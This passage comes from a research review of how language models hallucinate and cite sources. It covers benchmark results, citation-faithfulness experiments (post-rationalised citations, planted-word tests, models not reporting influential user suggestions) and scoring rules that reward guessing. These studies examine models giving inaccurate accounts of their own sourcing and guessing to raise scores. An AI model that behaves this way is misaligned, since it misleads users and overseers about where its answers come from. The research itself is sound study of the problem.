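Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately for research questions. Without search, 38.6% of Opus's claims failed on the reference and 83.9% on the content. With search, these rates fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell less than Opus's, from 73.8% to 51.6%.

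Search mostly eliminated citations that had wrong details or pointed to works that don't exist, but it did much less to reduce claims that go beyond the cited work. With search, 29.6% of Opus's claims failed. Bad references accounted for 7.0% of claims, and the other 22.6% correctly cited a real work that didn't support them. A reader who looked up each reference without reading it would catch about a quarter of Opus's failures and about an eighth of GPT-5.2's.

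Some of these failures come from the models' limited tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links their searches returned. A model might read a paper's abstract in the search results, cite the paper, and fill in the details from memory or by guessing. Better tools should reduce failures like this.

Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in content failures. If so, Claude scored better partly because it cited sources that are easier to read and summarise correctly, though a researcher might still prefer the original papers.

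HalluHard has no version with the same questions but no citation requirement, so it can't show whether the requirement leads models to invent references or makes them more careful.

### Follow-up questions and longer reasoning

Failure rates rose in later turns in all three fields that require citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the context. As evidence, they report that across seven models, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, with GPT-5.2 (without extended reasoning) repeating the most.

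For six of the seven models that share was under 13%, so copying old references can't be the main source of later errors, although a model might repeat a mistaken claim under a new reference. The questions also change. The model playing the user is told to be specific and to build on the conversation, so later questions may ask about details that few sources cover. Asking the same question at the first and third turns would separate the two explanations.

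In programming, failure rates fell in later turns, which fits the idea that the questions matter. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to tasks that begin broadly ("build X") and narrow to fixing one function.

Reasoning before answering lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate in law from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although the rate was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. More reasoning also produced longer answers with more references, which created more opportunities for error.

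A side experiment by Fan and colleagues bears on the rule to search when unsure. They wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained fairly often when the item was invented, but tended to give wrong answers when it was obscure and real. The researchers attribute this to the few traces an obscure item leaves in the training data, which are enough to prompt a guess. If that's right, models are least likely to be unsure on the topics where they most need to search.

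### How reliable is the judge?

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The automatic judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. On content, an OpenAI model with web search matched it 84.9% of the time, and SAFE 81.8%. With so few claims, the 3-point gap between the best two judges may be due to chance.

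Two students who had read the same paper disagreed on the content of 7.5% of claims, so some of the judge's 12.1% disagreement reflects unclear cases.

That 12.1% disagreement is large compared with a failure rate of 30%. If every disagreement were a good claim that the judge had rejected, the students would have put the rate at about 18%. If every disagreement were a bad claim that the judge had accepted, they would have put it at about 42%. The errors probably partly cancel out. Comparisons between models are safer than the rates themselves, because the same judge scored every model. But agreement on ten replies about research papers shows little about how well the judge handles law or medicine.

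### Answering from a supplied document

HalluHard lets models choose their sources. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) tests a task closer to the staff assistant's, in which the model must write a detailed answer based only on a document it is given. The benchmark has 1,719 examples with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*. Judge models first reject replies that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. They then check whether the document supports everything in the reply.

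Google released a second version with better judge models as part of a wider set of factuality tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives these grounding scores from December 2025:

| Model | Grounding | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro knew far more than its predecessor but did worse at grounding. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model better at keeping to a document. It may even make the model worse at this, if the model adds true details from memory that aren't in the document, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

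LLM Stats lists a score of 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly 14 points higher than the released model's score on the second version of FACTS Grounding. The model may have changed a little before release, but stricter judging is more likely to explain most of the gap. Two scores labelled "FACTS Grounding" shouldn't be compared without checking which version each comes from.

Gemini's 74.2% is also not directly comparable with the roughly 70% of claims that Opus got right on HalluHard, because FACTS Grounding scores whole replies, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail a reply. Small error rates add up across claims, as they do over repeated runs. A reply with ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being supported, passes only about 74% of the time.

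Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind partly measure how well models follow instructions. A model that adds a true fact from memory has broken the instruction to use only the document, but it hasn't made anything up. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure how prone models are to making things up. It matters less to a company that has imposed the documents-only rule, because the company wants to know how often the assistant will break that rule.

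### Legal research and the news

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that retrieve real cases and statutes before answering. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations. The researchers wrote just over 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated about 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated 43% of the time.

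Retrieval therefore helped, but much less than the advertising implied. A promise of hallucination-free linked citations can be true in the sense that every link opens a real case, even if the case doesn't support the answer. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately.

These tools have changed since 2024, so the percentages describe earlier versions. HalluHard's legal section reuses 200 of the questions, but its rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because Magesh and colleagues judged whole answers and included false answers in their rates even when a source supported them.

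News answers have similar problems. In the 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC described above, journalists assessed about 3,000 replies from four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing was the most common cause, with serious problems such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of replies. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%, so at least 11% of all replies had a serious sourcing problem without a major accuracy problem. Many of those were probably true but unsupported, like the "16 weeks" in the table above.

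Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters are well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their articles, but they aren't neutral, because they have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism.

An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found that 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the cited article. A reader could easily miss this, because the link works and the article is about the right subject. To catch the error, she would have to search the article for the exact words.

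## Citation faithfulness: whether the model used the source it cites

Even when a cited passage fully supports an answer, the model may not have used it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a passage that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model could take the answer from the passage, or it could produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the passage because it agrees. The reply and citation look the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened.

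*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citation correctness, which means that the cited source supports the claim, from citation faithfulness. A citation is faithful if the source was among the documents the model received, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. The paper uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a document to match. The matching can be shallow; for example, a model that only looks for the word "Berlin" might cite a passage about the city's nightlife.

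(Many papers use "faithfulness" for something else, namely whether a source supports a claim. That is citation correctness in the terms used here.)

### Does it matter if the answer is right?

One view is that it doesn't matter whether the model used the source it cites, because a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there has what she needs. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that corroborate a statement from sources that contributed to it, meaning the training documents that led the model to produce it. This distinction provides a basis for the view, because corroboration doesn't depend on the model. The same page would still support the same sentence if a different model had written it. However, Worledge, Shen and colleagues argue that many uses need more than corroboration.

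This is convincing when the reader actually checks the source and the source settles the matter. If the employee opens this year's leave page and reads "16 weeks", where the assistant got the number doesn't affect her leave.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, take the opposite position, that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. That seems too strong. If the model's memory and an independent page agree, that is some evidence for the answer, arguably more than if the model had just copied the page.

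The main problem is that a model can select sources that match what it learned in training. Suppose a search returns three pages on the legal minimum for parental leave, two with the new figure and one with the old. A model that learned the old figure could cite only the page that gives it. A reader who opens that page would find the figure but wouldn't learn that the other two pages give a different one.

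Faithfulness also matters to whoever maintains the documents. The company expects that correcting a page will correct the assistant's answers, but this only works if the answers come from the page. If they come from the model's memory, they look well sourced until the policy changes, and then the assistant keeps giving the old figure.

### Removing or altering the passage

The text of a reply doesn't show whether the model used the source it cites, so researchers change the context and observe how the reply changes. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that faithful citations should meet. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or at least what the model bases it on. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation.

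The simplest test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the passage mattered, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have used the passage the first time and relied on memory or another passage the second. Removing the Berlin passage, for example, would show almost nothing, since nearly every model will answer "Berlin" without it.

Researchers can test whether an answer comes from the passage or from the model's memory by altering the passage. Abbas and colleagues applied this substitution method, taken from research on knowledge conflicts, to answers with citations. They replaced a value in the passages that also appeared in the answer, usually a date. If the model still gave the old value, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

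The tests covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, with 800 questions for each model. The share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how far off the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is 150 years off is reasonable, so the lowest figure is probably the best guide to ordinary use. Accepting the false date isn't always a good sign either. Given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered "June 29, 1967" and cited them, so the citation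 was faithful even though the answer was obviously wrong.

In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, which included the passage's value, the value it had learned, and a warning that the source looked wrong.

An alteration also has to be complete. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title. Fixing this cut the measured rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

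The most relevant result for the staff assistant is that 13.2% of the tested model's claims came from memory when it could produce the value without any passages, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. The assistant couldn't state the company's leave policy without passages, but it could probably state the legal minimum.

Abbas and colleagues also ran automatic support checkers on the answers, and these did no better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That argument is right in principle, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. The cited passages therefore contradicted the claims from memory, and the checkers should have flagged them. The experiment actually shows that these checkers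 are bad at detecting a wrong date.

### Planted words and the control they need

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a few matching words could lead Command R+ to cite a document that didn't support its claim. They took words from the model's own reply, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to an unsupportive document, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document for that statement in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but not cited.

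In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this test with an added control. Their model received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from that answer to another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article on Ledger was still there.

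To know how often the planted words cause such a switch, one also has to know how often the model would have cited the passage without them:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always picks the most likely token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim.

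Another version shows why the control is necessary. It planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of that passage. The model cited the passage 100% of the time without the planted words and 79–90% of the time with them. Without the control, the second figure would look like widespread post-rationalisation.

Khan and Bhuyan used the main version to test whether training a model to find correct answers also makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other groups had trained from it. The training rewarded all three agents for correct final answers, and also rewarded R-Search for some of its search steps. The test used about 500 questions from each of the four question sets. The table shows the share of claims whose citation moved to the doctored passage.

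| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

They summarise the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That figure fits two of the three sets, but the combined rate for all three is about one in eight.

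None of the agents clearly improved on the base model. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The lack of clear improvement isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on whether an agent cited the right passage.

The comparison is limited because the agents were trained to run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. Citation faithfulness might differ when the agents choose their own sources.

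"One in seven" is the rate at which planted words moved a citation. It doesn't measure how often everyday citations are unfaithful, since real documents seldom contain words copied from the model's own answer. In the Joker example, the original citation was correct and may well have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the doctored passage does contain some of the claim's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be said to be following its instructions by citing it. They haven't checked by hand how often this applies. The test does show that a citation sometimes depends on matching words instead of on meaning.

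### How a model decides to cite

Another approach is to look for the mechanism inside the model. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one, and told the model to cite the document only if the answer came from it. Right after the answer, the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop, so they measured how strongly it favoured the bracket.

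They then used activation patching, which copies one component's internal values from one run into the other. If copying a component's values from the run with the unrelated document stops the model from citing, that component matters for citing. They found that citing depends on many attention heads and other layers, not a single component, and is easier to disrupt than to restore. Disrupting one particular head removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring a single head typically brought back only 10–30%.

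An early step seems to mark the word "Uganda" in the question as one that also appears in the document. Later layers pass this mark on and combine it with other signals. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the factors that most affected the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be a process parallel to answering, based on shallow cues such as a shared name rather than on how the model found the answer.

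This would explain why four planted words can move a citation, but the evidence is incomplete. The unrelated documents were about different subjects, so the name alone was enough to distinguish the two conditions. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate.

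They could, however, control citing to some extent. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening those components removed 9 of 13 wrong citations. On harder questions with several documents, the same amplification raised the share of replies that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

### Training models to say what influenced them

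A more direct remedy is to train the model to report what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?*, mostly with suggestions from users, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". They asked each model to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer relied on, or "none".

To find out whether the suggestion really mattered, they use a removal test. The model answers once with the suggestion and four times without it. If it gives the suggested answer with the suggestion and at most once without it, the suggestion was influential. If it gives that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or didn't adopt it in the first place, the suggestion was not influential. They leave out cases in between. Two errors are then possible:

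- **Omission:** the suggestion was influential, but the model doesn't name it.
- **False attribution:** the suggestion was not influential, but the model names it.

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50.

Eleven leading commercial models scored only 0.50 to 0.66. Most of them hardly ever named the suggestion. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 10% of the cases where it made a difference, and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it made no difference.

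Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models with a method called CREDIT. They took each model's own replies, kept the reasoning and the answer, and rewrote only the last line to match the result of the removal test. This required no human labelling. The table shows the results for user suggestions before and after training.

| Model | Omission | False attribution | Balanced accuracy |
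|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89. The rule does well because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. It is useless on answers that agree with the suggestion, so those are a better test. Qwen3-8B's score on them rose from 0.49 to 0.77, so it learned something that users couldn't see for themselves.

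The effect of the training depends on where it applies. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning instead, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users read.

The range of training examples also matters. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of a search tool's output, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information, including retrieved passages and tool outputs, improved reporting for all four, and the improvement partly carried over to new kinds. On longer passages written to argue for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. The model hardly improved at reporting the influence of notes in the system prompt.

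A report of influence can't replace a citation. If the model would have answered "Berlin" anyway, the correct final line under CREDIT is "none", even if a passage supports the answer. A company with a grounding requirement would still want the citation so that readers can check the claim. The removal test also has the weakness described above, because it counts a passage as not influential whenever the model could have given the same answer without it.

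### Citing while answering or afterwards

A system can add citations as it writes, or write the answer first and then look for sources. Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterward unfaithful by design, because they can't reflect how the model reached its answer. By their own definition, this is slightly too strong, because the later search may, by coincidence, pick the passage the model used.

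In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) compared the two orders on questions about tables, using six small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each step of an answer had to cite particular table cells in a fixed format. Their method trains a model to cite as it reasons, first on 900 worked examples and then with rewards, mainly for citing cells that support the step. On average, 99% of the trained models' answers had a valid format. When untrained models answered first and then added the cell references, about 12% of their answers did.

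The researchers conclude that citing has to be part of reasoning, but they compare trained models with untrained ones. Untrained models that cited as they reasoned produced a valid format 38% of the time, so the order makes a difference, but a much smaller one than the gap between 99% and 12%. Most of the failures were empty or badly formatted replies rather than wrong citations. If the support scores count invalid replies as zero, as the figures imply, the valid replies from untrained models were about equally poorly supported in either order. Larger models have much less trouble with formats, so the result may not apply to them.

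The study's "faithfulness" score measures whether the cited cells support each step, as judged by a separate model, not whether the model used them. The average score rose from 0.22 after the worked examples alone to 0.83 with the rewards. The same judge model supplied the reward in training, which may inflate the improvement. Without the reward for support, the largest Llama model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.03, while its answers stayed about as accurate. Here too, a reward for correct answers did not improve citations.

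Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, got more favourable results for adding citations after the answer is written. They compared several methods of doing this with several that cite during writing, nearly all using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. On one set of open questions, the most advanced method of adding citations afterwards included 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited during writing. Citing during writing was more precise at verifying single claims. The methods differed in more than timing, so timing may not have caused these gaps.

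A second pass can therefore be a good way to give readers something to check, at least when it includes a proper search, but it doesn't show what the model used. Citing along the way doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since the models tested by Abbas and colleagues and by Khan and Bhuyan all cited sources as they answered.

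## When it is better not to answer: error costs and scoring

When the staff assistant has no page to cite, it can still guess, and some of its guesses will be right. Whether a guess is worth making depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm it does if it is wrong.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and an error costs $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

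$$p - (1-p)L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only when this is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. It rises to 50% when an error loses 1 point, 75% when it loses 3, and 90% when it loses 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) should reject an input instead of labelling it.

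$L$ determines which of the two versions of the staff assistant from the first section is better. On 100 questions, version A got 68 right and 12 wrong and abstained on 20. Version B answered all 100 and got 72 right and 28 wrong.

| Cost of an error ($L$) | Threshold | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 72 |
| 1 | 50% | 56 | 44 |
| 3 | 75% | 32 | −12 |
| 9 | 90% | −40 | −180 |

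B scores higher than A only if the penalty for an error, $L$, is less than 0.25 points. B was right on 20% of the extra questions it answered, which is the rule's threshold for answering when $L = 0.25$. At $L = 9$, even the cautious version A scores lower than an assistant that never answers.

To choose $L$, the company has to compare a correct answer and a wrong one with abstaining. Suppose a correct answer about parental leave saves the employee a ten-minute call to the personnel department, while a wrong one wastes 90 minutes of her time on average because she has to redo her plans. Then $L$ is 9, and the assistant should be more than 90% sure before it answers. For a question about the canteen's opening hours, a wrong answer might waste only ten minutes, so 50% is enough.

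The rule depends on the real probability of being right, which a model can only estimate. Version A labeled 40 of its answers "90% sure", and 30 of those (75%) were right. With $L = 5$ the threshold is about 83%, so a model that relied on that label would give all 40 answers and lose a net 20 points.

Using a single $L$ for all errors is also a simplification. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study.

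### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess too often because of the way developers train and test them. They made the case at greater length in an earlier version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes errors on rarely seen facts likely, even if the training text contains no errors.
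2. Most influential tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing raises the score.
3. Developers select and adjust their models to score well on those tests.
4. Therefore, guessing survives the later training that is supposed to remove it.

Premise 1 is a mathematical result, but premises 2 and 3 are claims about how the industry works, so they need a different kind of evidence.

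### Premise 1: "Is it valid?"

The proof compares writing a text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The judging test consists half of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training data, and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It counts a text as valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

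$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model writes texts above the cut-off with how often those texts occur in its training data.

For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as an error and gets the valid half of the test wrong. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random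 is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a large $\delta$, since real text mostly contains answers. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if a model wrote its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. So the theorem shows that a model can't both imitate its training text well and avoid errors on facts it has no way of knowing, but it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable.

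A second theorem gives a rough size for the problem. It covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

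where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. The bound builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. In a sample, the share of observations that occur only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

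Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, but the correction terms are small only for large datasets. They lower this minimum by about one percentage point, to 19%, with a billion examples, and by about 12 points, to 8%, with a million.

The theorem assumes that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, though they expect more errors when the assumption fails. They also cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

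It is less clear how many of today's errors the bound explains. The titles of books and articles usually appear on more than one web page, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the strongest models' remaining trouble with Wikipedia facts is mostly in retrieving facts they have stored, which is a different problem from never having learned them.

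More basically, the theorem applies only to models straight out of pretraining, which few people use. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so the argument needs the other two premises to explain why it hasn't done so more often.

### Premise 2: do most tests reward guessing?

When a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, $L$ is 0. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and an abstention has none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests that appeared on four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine of them gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

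A clear example comes from a test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a certain Mexican general was vice president. The questions were asked once as written and once with an instruction to make a best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
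| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score on plain questions came from caution, not from knowing less. That caution was also well placed, because when told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions and its accuracy rose by only 6 points, which means roughly one in ten of the added answers was right.

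The premise was well supported in 2025 but is somewhat weaker now. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, 5% of a model's total score now depends on how rarely it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. The company's version of a legal benchmark also gives no credit for a document with a serious hallucination, but it gives none for abstaining either.

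For some tasks, it is reasonable to score both errors and abstentions as 0. If a programmer runs automatic tests on every change a model proposes, a wrong change wastes only a few minutes, so $L$ is small and the model should usually try. Factual questions are different because the user often has no quick way to check the answer.

### Premise 3: do scores steer development?

This is the least tested premise. Kalai and colleagues note that developers report results on the same few tests when they release a model. For example, Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on several of the ten. These reports show that developers care about the scores, but not that any developer has rejected a more cautious model because of them.

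A developer can evidently accept a slightly lower accuracy score in exchange for far fewer errors, as OpenAI did when it released a newer small model to follow o4-mini. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which has the same title as the 2025 paper, reports that the newer model scored 22% on SimpleQA with an error rate of 26%, while o4-mini scored 24% with an error rate of 75%.

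Training rewards provide a more direct route from scoring to behaviour. The small search agent that Zhang, Fan and colleagues rewarded only for correct final answers, for example, almost never abstained. This supports the general idea that scoring shapes behaviour, but it shifts some of the responsibility. Outside groups design many of the public tests, while developers choose their own training rewards. (Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper listed OpenAI as their employer.)

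### Stating the penalty in the question

Test designers have penalized language models for errors before, but usually after the model answers and without telling it. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For example, a mistake might lose 3 points, or "I don't know" might earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

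The two wordings lead to the same decision. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and an error earns 0, answering is better only when $p > t$. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns these values into 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, which is the original scheme with $L = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$, $L$ is 3. (The 2025 version gives 2, which is a slip.)

If the penalty for errors is unstated, we can't say which of two models is better in general. Version B of the staff assistant scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but version A scores higher when each error loses a point, and neither is told which rule applies. With an open rubric, which states the penalty, a single model can do well under both rules by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. People do this in exams that announce a penalty for wrong answers, as the American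 SAT once did.

Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench for programming. They think a separate hallucination test can't do much while most other scores reward guessing.

They raise the main objection themselves, which is that real users rarely state a threshold. An employee who asks about her leave doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could follow open rubrics perfectly and still guess whenever the prompt doesn't mention points. A test with unstated penalties that match the situation could measure whether a model recognises that an error about a medical dose matters more than one about a film title. It would be hard to agree on the penalty for each kind of error.

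The scheme is also limited to three outcomes. It treats a date that is one day off like one that is a century off, and has no place for "probably 16 weeks, but check with personnel". Stated confidence can't simply replace the scheme because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### A consistency check on SimpleQA

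To find out whether the scoring method affects which models look best, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models of early 2026. The model answers the same question twice, independently, and checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score with an error penalty of $L = 1$ from 0.43 to 0.52. This score is the correct share minus the wrong share, so the wrong share fell from $0.71 - 0.43 = 0.28$ to $0.61 - 0.52 = 0.09$. The rest are abstentions, which rose from 1% to 30%. Selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that the model got right, rose from $0.71/0.99$, or 72%, to $0.61/0.70$, or 87%.

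The same calculation works for the other models. The published scores have only two decimals, so each share could be off by about a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
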